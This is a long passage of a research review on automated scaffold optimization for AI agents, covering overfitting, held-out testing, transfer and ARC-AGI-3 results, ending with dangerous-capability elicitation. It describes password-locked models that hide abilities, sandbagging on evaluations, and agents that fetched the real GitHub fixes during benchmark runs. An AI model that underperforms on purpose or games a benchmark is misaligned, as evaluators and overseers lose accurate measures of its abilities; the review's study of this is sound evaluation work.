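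Discarding old versions does more damage in longer searches, because each revision builds on the last. The Darwin Gödel Machine lost nearly all its gains without its archive. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports similar collapses with AHE, the method Wang and colleagues tested. The study used 80 search tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 55 test tasks from the same sources. In separate experiments, AHE used the results of 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks for each update.

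| Tasks read per update | Completed updates | Test success, first → last scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 of 40 | 38.2% → 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 of 20 | 40.0% → 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 of 10 | 41.8% → 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 of 5 | 41.8% → 25.5% |

With 10 tasks per update, almost every update went through, yet the final scaffold solved eight fewer test tasks than the first. Zheng and colleagues argue that 20 tasks gave the best balance between too little evidence and too much to analyse. But their table has only one result for each size, and the two bad results involved faults in the scaffold's own code, so those two experiments may have ended on a broken version by chance.

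Even the successful experiment nearly failed. After its fourth pass through the search tasks, the scaffold solved only six of the 80 tasks, down from 34 at the start, because of an error in how it constructed messages. The fifth pass fixed the error, and the scaffold then solved 43. Another experiment, which used only academic questions, ended with a scaffold that solved none of the test tasks. The version from its third pass had solved 47.3%, and keeping that version would have given a gain of 7.3 points.

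### Benchmarks that seal the test set

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, made it technically impossible for the meta-agent to reach the test tasks, which stay on a separate server. The meta-agent can read full logs from 20% of the tasks. It sees only an overall score for another 40%, the selection set, and nothing from the remaining 40%. It can run each of the first two sets in full four times, and must then submit one scaffold. The server runs that scaffold three times on each test task and reports its normalized gain,

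$$g = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{1 - s_{\text{old}}},$$

the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. Rising from 20% to 60% and rising from 60% to 80% both count as 0.5.

Across 111 runs, five models acted as meta-agents on four benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did best on three, with gains of up to 0.63 on questions about office documents, 0.48 on web research and 0.29 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on web research and Terminal-Bench 2.0 were too small to distinguish from zero. The best gains are much larger than the noise, so searches can clearly produce scaffolds that help on unseen tasks.

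But the starting scaffolds were deliberately basic, and the one for GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools, did not work at all. Ursekar and colleagues also ran five widely available scaffolds with the same models on the same test tasks. Converting the gains back into scores allows a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best searched scaffold | Best available scaffold |
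|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |

The scaffolds found by search performed about as well as publicly available ones, except on Terminal-Bench, where they scored 15 points lower. A developer who reported only the gain over the starting scaffold would make the model seem to have gained abilities it already had with standard software.

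In most runs, the submitted scaffold's test score was lower than the best selection score from the search. The test tasks may have been harder, so Ursekar and colleagues say only that the visible scores were optimistic. Running the starting scaffold on both sets would help show whether the test tasks were harder, since no search had selected it for its score on either set.

HarnessOpt-Bench builds on software from an earlier study by the same group, *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026). *VeRO* used 105 runs of coding agents to improve scaffolds for GPT-4.1 mini, plus 15 runs of the prompt optimizer GEPA for comparison. Scores rose on tasks that depend on tools. With the best setup, success on customer service tasks in a simulated shop rose from 38% to 55%, and accuracy on factual questions with access to Wikipedia rose from 61% to 73%. GAIA scores rose from 7% to 26%, but selection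 may have inflated that gain because GAIA had no separate test set.

Scores on reasoning tasks hardly changed, going from 60% to 64% on graduate-level science questions and from 87% to 86% on competition mathematics. Giving the search up to 32 evaluations instead of eight didn't help on either. Hu and colleagues had seen similarly small gains in science. A scaffold can let a model look up an order or a fact, but it helps less when the reasoning itself is hard.

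### Limits on edits and stricter acceptance

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent overfitting during the search. It blocks any edit that names a particular task or test, and any code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. It allows general advice that comes with a condition the model can check on a new task. The method edits only the code in one version of the scaffold and only the instructions in another, then merges the useful edits. It accepts a round's changes only if the better version beats the current scaffold.

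Five rounds of scaffold evolution raised GPT-5.4's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues report that the evolved scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models, and they rightly treat those results as more informative than the 12-point gain.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, add limits based on noise and cost. Early candidates may combine several edits, but later ones may contain only a few, so that the meta-agent can tell which edit made the difference. A separate model reads each candidate before it is scored and rejects anything specific to the benchmark. The method also measures rerun noise by scoring the original scaffold repeatedly. If $S^*$ is the best score so far and $\delta$ the size of the noise, a new candidate needs a score of at least

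$$\hat S \ge S^* - \delta.$$

Suppose the best score is 80 and the noise is 2 points. A candidate that scores 78.5 remains eligible, but a later one that scores 77 does not, even if it is within 2 points of the current scaffold's 78.5. Without this fixed floor, scores could fall by a point or so at a time, with each drop small enough to be dismissed as noise. If a candidate has a clear gain, its extra cost must also be in proportion to that gain.

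Xia and colleagues ran their search on 120 legal tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They then tested the resulting scaffold on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three benchmarks of professional work that the search had not used.

| Scaffold | Tasks that guided the search | New tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
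| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness gained the most on the guiding tasks and RRSI the least. All the methods did about equally well on new tasks from the same benchmark, but on the other benchmarks RRSI gained 3.9 points, while the other methods in the table gained less than 1 point or got worse. Removing only the acceptance rules lowered RRSI's average on those benchmarks to 41.0, and removing only the limits on proposals lowered it to 41.9.

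These results are encouraging, but the comparison has no margins of error, so the 2.6-point difference between RRSI and its version without acceptance rules may not be reliable. RRSI's scaffold also used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting scaffold, which never got the same budget. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the version without limits used 3.80 million tokens and gained only 0.6 points.

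Small edits may not be safer, either. In Lehmann and Vahdati's runs, broad rewrites raised the unseen score by 3.75 points on average, while contained changes lowered it by 0.20. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that large changes are more likely to fail on unseen tasks. Small edits make it easier to find out what worked, which is useful in a search that lasts dozens of rounds.

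### The held-out sample that each claim needs

Meta-Harness looks as good as RRSI in the same-benchmark column, but the other-benchmark column shows barely any improvement to the scaffold. Which column matters depends on how general the claim is. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality and match each with a kind of held-out sample.

| Claim about the scaffold | What to hold out | Example |
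|---|---|---|
| It works on tasks like those in the search | New tasks from the same source | Xia and colleagues' 40 legal tasks |
| It does one kind of job even when conditions shift | The same job under other conditions | A coding task with different software versions |
| It works throughout a domain | Kinds of task that the search did not include | Fixing bugs after a search on Terminal-Bench |
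| It works in general | Whole domains | Legal questions after a search on Terminal-Bench |

A developer who wants to repair software with a scaffold needs only the first or second kind of evidence, but supporting a claim about a model's coding ability requires the third. The earlier definition of latent capability includes the kind of task, so specifying that kind also determines what to hold out.

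Tasks from one benchmark can differ a little or a lot. Two legal tasks may call for similar documents, whereas each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own rules. Lehmann and Vahdati's 20 games are therefore a harder test than "same benchmark" implies, and are closer to the third row than the first.

There is some evidence that evolved scaffolds help on unseen tasks in the same domain. With Claude Opus 4.8, RRSI searched for a scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the result scored 80.2% on the tasks used in the search, up 6.0 points. The same scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, from 82.0% to 83.8%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.2 points on SWE-bench. For both models, most of the gain did not carry over to SWE-bench, although SWE-bench also had less room for improvement.

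*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested transfer to more distant tasks. Its system stores a diagnosis of each task attempted during the search. For a new task, it looks up similar past successes and failures and adjusts the scaffold once, without feedback from that task. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it scored 80.6% on 18 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 72.2% for the Codex scaffold.

Huang and colleagues then applied the scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench to six other benchmarks. The score rose by 5.9 points on a set of difficult software tasks, from 0.706 to 0.765, and by 3.0 points on both a multilingual knowledge test and a test of refusing harmful requests. It rose by 0.1 points on Chinese law and stayed the same on the other two, where the baseline was already at or near 100%. The software scores match 12 and 13 successes out of 17, and the two 3.0-point gains match one extra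 success out of 33. These gains are too small to show that the scaffold transferred, but the results do suggest that moving it to other domains did no great harm.

However, moving a scaffold to new tasks can lower scores. In one VeRO run, Ursekar and colleagues saw a scaffold gain almost 6 points on GAIA but lose 17.8 on short factual questions. The meta-agent had added a tool that checked answers in several steps, which helped with long questions but hurt performance on simple ones.

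### Transfer to another model

Searches usually run with one model, and developers would like to reuse the scaffold when the next model comes out. The clearest success is in the VeRO study, where a scaffold that the search built for GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-4.1's score in the simulated shop from 55% to 79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 59% to 81%. On GAIA, the corresponding scaffold raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6.

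MemoHarness's Terminal-Bench scaffold improved all six other models that Huang and colleagues tried, by 10 points on average. The consistency is reassuring, but all six were tested on the same 18 tasks, so the scaffold could have helped every model just by suiting those tasks. RRSI's scaffold for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 11.2% to 14.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The gain is three more tasks solved, all from the set that had guided the search. For comparison, Meta-Harness's retrieval method for mathematics helped all five models in its test.

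Zheng and colleagues found less consistency. The scaffold that AHE built with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised a GLM model's test score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The scaffold built with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. They traced these differences to the failures each search had worked on. DeepSeek's failures led to edits for recovering from tool errors, while GPT-5.4's led to stricter checks on finished files. That explanation is plausible, but each score change amounts to between two and four of the 55 tasks.

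*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to write a useful update from the ability to use one well, which these tests mix together. Lehmann and Vahdati's swaps show why that distinction is useful. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help Terra and Luna, weaker models in the same family, play better, so those models were limited as players. Scaffolds written by Claude Sonnet 5 scored close to zero even when Sol played, so the problem in that case was the scaffolds.

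Testing a claim about one model's latent capability requires new tasks, while transfer to other models is a separate advantage. If a scaffold lets Sol solve new tasks, Sol has that capability even if the scaffold does nothing for Terra. Xia and colleagues write that a mechanism that helps only the model it was searched with is an artifact of that model. That is a fair objection to calling the scaffold reusable, but it does not count against the measurement of the original model.

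### A changed environment

The environment includes everything around the task that the scaffold does not control, such as software versions, time limits, the behaviour of tools and the program that checks the answer. A scaffold may depend on any of these without containing any facts about a task. For example, it might have evolved to stop after 25 minutes because the benchmark allowed 30.

There is little direct evidence on this kind of transfer. Xia and colleagues' other benchmarks use different tools and grading, but also different tasks, so nobody can tell which change hurt performance more. HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the environment identical throughout. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that a search may therefore reward tricks that exploit a fixed evaluation. They propose small random changes to the cases, tools and checking programs in future versions.

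A simple experiment would be to run a search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, then score the original and searched scaffolds on both 2.0 and the repaired version 2.1. If the searched scaffold's lead came mainly from working around faults in the tasks, it would shrink on the 28 repaired tasks and remain on the other 61. Time limits should be tested separately, since they explained most of the difference between Codex and Terminus-2.

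### Choosing the final scaffold more reliably

A search can produce a scaffold that transfers to unseen tasks but fail to select it. Luo and colleagues' EvalAlloc compares most candidates on a small shared set of informative tasks and saves a final round for the leaders. This roughly halved the number of evaluations without lowering test scores.

A task is informative if the candid scaffolds' underlying pass rates on it differ. Suppose scaffold A passes one task 90% of the time and scaffold B passes it 10% of the time, while both pass a second task half the time. Results will vary on both tasks, but only the first task helps show which scaffold is better. A search that picks tasks only because their results vary will include many like the second. Running the same scaffold more than once on each task can distinguish the two kinds. Selecting informative tasks distorts the scores, so developers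 should use those scores only to rank scaffolds.

The final round protects against luck in the earlier ones if it counts only new runs. In the earlier example of 50 equally good scaffolds on the same 89 tasks, rerun noise is 2.8 points and the winner looks 6.3 points too good. If the developer runs the top five and the original scaffold five more times each, the noise in each new average is about 1.3 points, and the best of the six will look about 1.6 points too good instead of 6.3. These runs take 2,670 attempts, on top of the 4,450 that the search used.

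Including the original scaffold uses 445 of those attempts and lets the developer keep that scaffold, which none of Lehmann and Vahdati's models did. In HarnessOpt-Bench, some meta-agents did submit the starting scaffold unchanged. But a developer who can run 445 more attempts may learn more from trying 445 new tasks once each than from trying the same 89 tasks five times each.

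## How much a scaffold changes what a fixed model can do

People still build most of the scaffolds in use, and researchers can compare them by running the same model in each. Changing the scaffold usually moves the score by less than 5 points on coding benchmarks, but it can move the score by tens of points on ARC-AGI-3.

### Coding agents

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use every day. Two of these, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long instructions, tools for searching and editing files, and automatic summaries of long histories. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and never shortens the history. Liu and Han used the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 447 others, and reran unchanged setups to measure how much scores vary by chance.

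On the hard tasks, each scaffold came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the remaining one. Changing the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original scaffold, while changing the model changed the result on 26%. Four of the models also ran on the larger set. There, Claude Code, the most elaborate scaffold, did about as well as mini-SWE-agent, the simplest, leading by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

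The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. When a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and all but one failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the length limit as an explanation for the gap but could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and by less than 2 on the larger set.

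The scaffolds differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, though success rates did not reliably differ. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

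Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report an even larger contrast. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. The factor of 40 is hard to believe. With one of the models, Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for the instructions, let alone the history. Goose probably doesn't count text it resends each turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token counting may contribute to the gap. Between OpenCode and the third scaffold, the factor was only 1.4 to 1.8.

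Other comparisons also found that changing the scaffold has little effect on scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explains 32% of the variance in success across 642 tasks, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If about half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points between models and 3 between scaffolds. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley study of seven models in three scaffolds, which also found differences of only a few points between scaffolds.

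Some published gaps are much larger. Liu and Han cite a study in which five scaffolds with the same model differed by 27.4 points. But in that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A large gap between coding scaffolds may therefore mean that one of them was poorly connected to the benchmark.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores under different scaffolds

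OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has played the same 25 public games at maximum reasoning effort in four scaffolds. OpenAI reported the first two scores in this table, and *Schema* reported the others.

| Scaffold | What the model can use | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| Official scaffold | Recent moves and its own short notes | 13.3% |
| The same game interface with two settings on | Its earlier reasoning, and summaries of older history | 38.3% |
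| Codex | Files, notes and a command line for running code | 62.3% |
| Schema | Tools for testing a program of the game's rules and planning with it | 96.7% |

Schema is a scaffold in which the model writes a program to predict what each move will do. The scaffold checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a good sequence of moves, and stops playing as soon as a prediction fails. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official scaffold, from 45.4% to 62.3% in Codex or Claude Code, and from 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema. Codex and Claude Code are general coding products not built for these games, yet switching to one of them from the official scaffold raised every combination's score by at least 25 points.

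The two settings in the second row fixed two memory problems. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

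GPT-6 Astra's large gap on the semi-private games appeared at all six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the provider adapter, a scaffold that preserves hidden reasoning. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize scores of 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in the adapted one.

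In the standard scaffold, Astra scored lowest at low reasoning effort and twice as high, 35.2%, with reasoning switched off. The scaffold keeps the model's visible replies but discards the private reasoning it does at low effort. One plausible explanation for the higher score is that the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply when it can't reason privately.

Some widely repeated comparisons mix different tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% in the provider adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard scaffold. Sol's 38.3% is often compared with the same 7.8%, but the right baseline is 13.3%, because 7.8% is Sol's leaderboard score on the semi-private games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score in the developers' own scaffold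 with its official 30.16%. This comparison probably mixes game sets too, because outside developers generally have only the public games.

### What a scaffold can repair

A scaffold controls what information reaches the model and what the model can do with it. It can save conclusions the model would otherwise lose, present a grid as text when the model misreads the picture, or let the model run code when it makes mistakes in long calculations. But if the model has all the relevant facts and still can't work out what follows from them, better storage won't help.

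The coding scaffolds in these comparisons already met most of those needs. Even mini-SWE-agent provides a command line, which lets the model read files, write programs and run tests. The project's files also serve as a memory, because the model can reread its earlier edits. A game keeps no such record of what the player has learned. The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold also did not let the model run code, so a better scaffold had much more to fix.

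If this explanation is right, a coding scaffold with too little memory should leave similar room for improvement. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this by limiting a coding model to 20,480 tokens of context. One version of the scaffold supplied the conversation in order. The other shortened old tool outputs as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks, and the first solved 43. The same changes also helped three other models without further tuning.

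In Liu and Han's study, a model that ran out of context was usually already failing at the task, so more context would not have helped. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts at the hard tasks ended because the history no longer fitted in the context. The other two scaffolds condense the history and almost never ran out, yet they failed most of the same tasks.

Memory and tools do not explain all of Schema's gain. Codex and Claude Code have both, but Schema beat them by 34 to 41 points. The scoring rule explains some of this gap because it penalises extra moves, whereas a coding agent can usually take extra steps without losing points. But Schema also finished more games. With Claude Fable 5, it won all 25, while Claude Code won 14.

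To find the source of the remaining gain, Schema's developers removed one part at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten public games that take people the most moves.

| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

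Every part of the scaffold seems to help, and performance fell most in the version that let the model carry on after a wrong prediction. In one level of the game LS20, the model in that version assumed it could use a refuelling station twice and made 42 more moves before running out of energy. A person could have told the model to check its predictions, but the complete scaffold makes it do so automatically. The remaining gain therefore comes from enforcing good habits that the model can follow but often neglects.

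### Whose ability a large gain shows

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but not to give it a French–English dictionary.

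For a game, the equivalent of the dictionary is a list of recorded winning moves. Keeping the model's own reasoning gives it only what it produced itself. Schema falls between the two. It provides a method for learning rules, but the model has to discover each game's rules and write them as code. The designers deserve credit for the method, but a model that could not infer rules or program would gain little from it.

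The method also works outside ARC-AGI-3. On 21 text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 with Schema and 11 with a basic scaffold. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic scaffold. In a large three-dimensional maze, it had collected 30 gems with Schema after 20,673 moves and 23 with Codex. These gains are good evidence that Schema does not depend on knowing one set of games. The small difference at maximum effort may mean that Astra finds a good method by itself when given enough time to think.

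ARC Prize also found that when Astra played in another scaffold that let it run code, it wrote its own board readers, game simulators and planners for each game. The choice of tools came from Astra, so people contributed less than they did in Schema, even though the resulting tools were similar.

Running a much weaker model in the same scaffold could help separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. A scaffold full of answers would work with almost any model, but one that relies on the model's reasoning would not. In Lehmann and Vahdati's swaps, weaker models gained nothing from a scaffold written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the ability of the model using the scaffold matters a great deal. Schema's main results cover only strong models, so they can't be used to determine how much the scaffold contributes.

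A scaffold can also give a model access to other people's solutions. In Liu and Han's early runs, where agents could use the web, those running DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The benchmark was not supposed to measure the ability to find existing fixes, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

### ARC Prize's rules and the replies to them

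ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard scaffold plain so that it can compare all models through the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with such a scaffold, deciding for itself what to write down. If people prepared a scaffold for the benchmark, the score would partly reflect their understanding of the games.

OpenAI replied that a plain scaffold can still favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. Its two settings were also standard features that existed before the experiment, and switching them on required no knowledge of the games.

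François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks general settings are fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all users of the company's API. Scaffolds that were built to solve the benchmark, or that contain knowledge of its format, are still not allowed. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

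Chollet's rule works well for comparing models, but it is stricter than a test of latent capability needs to be. The rule depends partly on why someone built a scaffold, so it could exclude a general idea because its inventor was thinking about ARC-AGI-3, even though the idea might work just as well on other games. A scaffold's contents and its results on sealed tasks are better evidence of latent capability than its history.

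Cost also helps to interpret these gains. The company Poetiq built a scaffold for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, that repeatedly revises its answers. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Much of the gain could therefore come from extra computation. This concern doesn't apply to Astra's gain, because its higher-scoring runs were also cheaper.

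The competition on the fully private games gives some support to the foundation's preference for general scaffolds. Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize, used a small open model in a light scaffold that lets it write and run Python. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, according to ARC Prize (2026). The third-placed entry had optional features for generating and judging several moves, but all of them were off in its best run. Tufa Labs went on to win the competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

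### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could reach, so nobody can tell how much of its ability a scaffold has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows how much hidden ability there is to recover.

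They tried to recover the hidden performance by training further without the password. For programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on programming solutions could also recover performance in mathematics. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability.

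The quality of the examples mattered. Solutions from a weaker model often left performance well below the password level, no matter how many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from those marked correct. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining code errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very poor one and rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

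A scaffold search could fail for a similar reason. If every early scaffold scores zero, the scores can't guide the search, although detailed logs might still help. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, especially on tasks it almost never solves.

The experiments are less informative about prompting. A prompt containing the password recovers full performance by design, and ordinary prompts produce only the weak performance. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test how much performance a determined search for better prompts could recover. They consider their models poorly suited to that test because they made no special effort to make the models resist such prompts.

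Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those researchers hide behind a password, because a password is a very simple trigger. In a small experiment, models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it later. The method also measures only whether training can recover abilities that some prompt could already bring out, not what the model could do with new tools.

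### Signs that a gain is latent capability

The single worked solution is convincing because it is small compared with the ability it restores. Similarly, two settings that store the model's own thoughts cannot contain the rules of dozens of unseen games, so when they add 37 points, the model must be supplying the rest. A long scaffold with many strategies leaves more doubt about how much the model supplies. But length alone is a poor guide, because one short line can contain an answer and a long program may only manage memory.

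Success on sealed tasks rules out stored answers, provided that nothing has leaked. Astra's result in the provider adapter is strong evidence against stored answers because it comes from the semi-private games, whereas Schema's ARC-AGI-3 scores come only from the public ones. When ARC Prize verifies an outside entry on ARC-AGI-3, it wants the public and semi-private scores to be within 15 points of each other. It described the public games as easier when the benchmark came out, but its testing policy now describes them as harder, so it expects the semi-private score to be higher. Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard fit the original description better. Until it is clearer which set is harder, running the old and new scaffolds on both sets is safer than comparing one score from each.

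Logs from before a scaffold change can also show that the model already had the ability. In the standard scaffold, Astra's notes already recorded game rules, positions and multi-step plans in a compact notation of its own. The evidence is even clearer for Opus 4.8 in the version of Schema without planning tools. When the model reached level 5 of LS20, its program correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, but it then worked out its route by hand and took 233 moves to finish. With the planning tools, it took 65. The model understood the rules without the tools, and the tools helped it use that understanding.

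Occasional success under the old scaffold is similar evidence, but it takes many attempts to find. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. Researchers who already know that a new scaffold works may read too much into old logs, since almost any failed run contains some sensible steps. A better test is to write down, before changing anything, which fault the new scaffold will repair and which failed tasks should start to pass. OpenAI's diagnosis could have been tested this way, because lost reasoning should hurt performance most in games where the player has to remember what it learned many moves earlier.

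## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a model, a company needs to know whether people could use it to break into computer networks, help make a weapon or cause other serious harm. A low score in a plain scaffold is a poor guide to how well the model could perform for a determined user. Evaluators therefore rely on elicitation, which means improving the prompts, tools and scaffold, or training the model further, until it performs as well as they can get it to. The main worry about scaffold search on ordinary benchmarks is that it makes scores too high, but in dangerous-capability evaluations a score that is too low can do more harm, because the company may release a dangerous model with too little protection.

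### A development suite and a test suite

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in 2024 for elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. It gives three reasons for doing this. Someone may steal the model, or download it if its weights are public, and then train it further. If the model is widely available, users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluators did not think of. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation, which is harder when evaluators are actively trying to make the model succeed.

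Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on a development suite and then measure it on a separate test suite. These suites correspond to the search set and test set in automated scaffold optimization, except that people do the search. METR asks evaluators to use the best available scaffold, with at least a command line, step-by-step reasoning and some way to handle tasks that exceed the model's context.

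METR then sorts the remaining failures by how easily more elicitation would fix them. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, such as when the scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators fix these even on the test suite, or count the run as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to fix these on the development suite but leave them unfixed on the test suite. Other failures are tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. For example, making an agent check every step reduces mistakes but may exhaust its budget. Evaluators may fix tradeoffs at test time, or work on them beforehand and accept any failures that remain.

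Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities can reasonably fix a failure on a test task, even though this would be cheating in an ordinary benchmark, because an attacker whose scaffold cut off the instructions would fix that too.

Overfitting can also make a model look safer than it is. METR treats a much higher score on the development suite as a warning sign, partly because an agent fitted to those tasks may do worse on the test suite than a less fitted one. It suggests testing a less fitted agent as well. That precaution would have mattered in the 12 runs by Lehmann and Vahdati in which the last revision did worse on unseen games than the original scaffold.

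METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the kinds of failure behaved as it expected.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if real use brings out something the tests did not, for example because the model did badly on the tests on purpose (sandbagging).

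Scaffold search mostly serves the first purpose. The evaluators stand in for attackers, so their result is an upper bound on what attackers could do only if the evaluators are at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who play the attacker. This team is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands in for, but not than the whole open-source community. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation whenever public scaffolds improve. Nobody can recall weights after releasing them, so an evaluation of an open model has to allow for scaffolds that do not exist yet.

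Scaffold search offers little protection against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms could do so in every candidate scaffold, leaving the search with no high scores to guide it. Redwood Research discusses training the model on some dangerous tasks and testing it on others, but warns that a model might sandbag only on the tasks left out of training.

### What an attacker could gain for under $36

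*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker with little money could improve a hacking agent. The attacker has an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a public scaffold made for hacking contests, and can use one H100 GPU for eight hours, for a total of less than $36. The attacker gets no help from experts or stronger models and learns only from whether attempts succeed.

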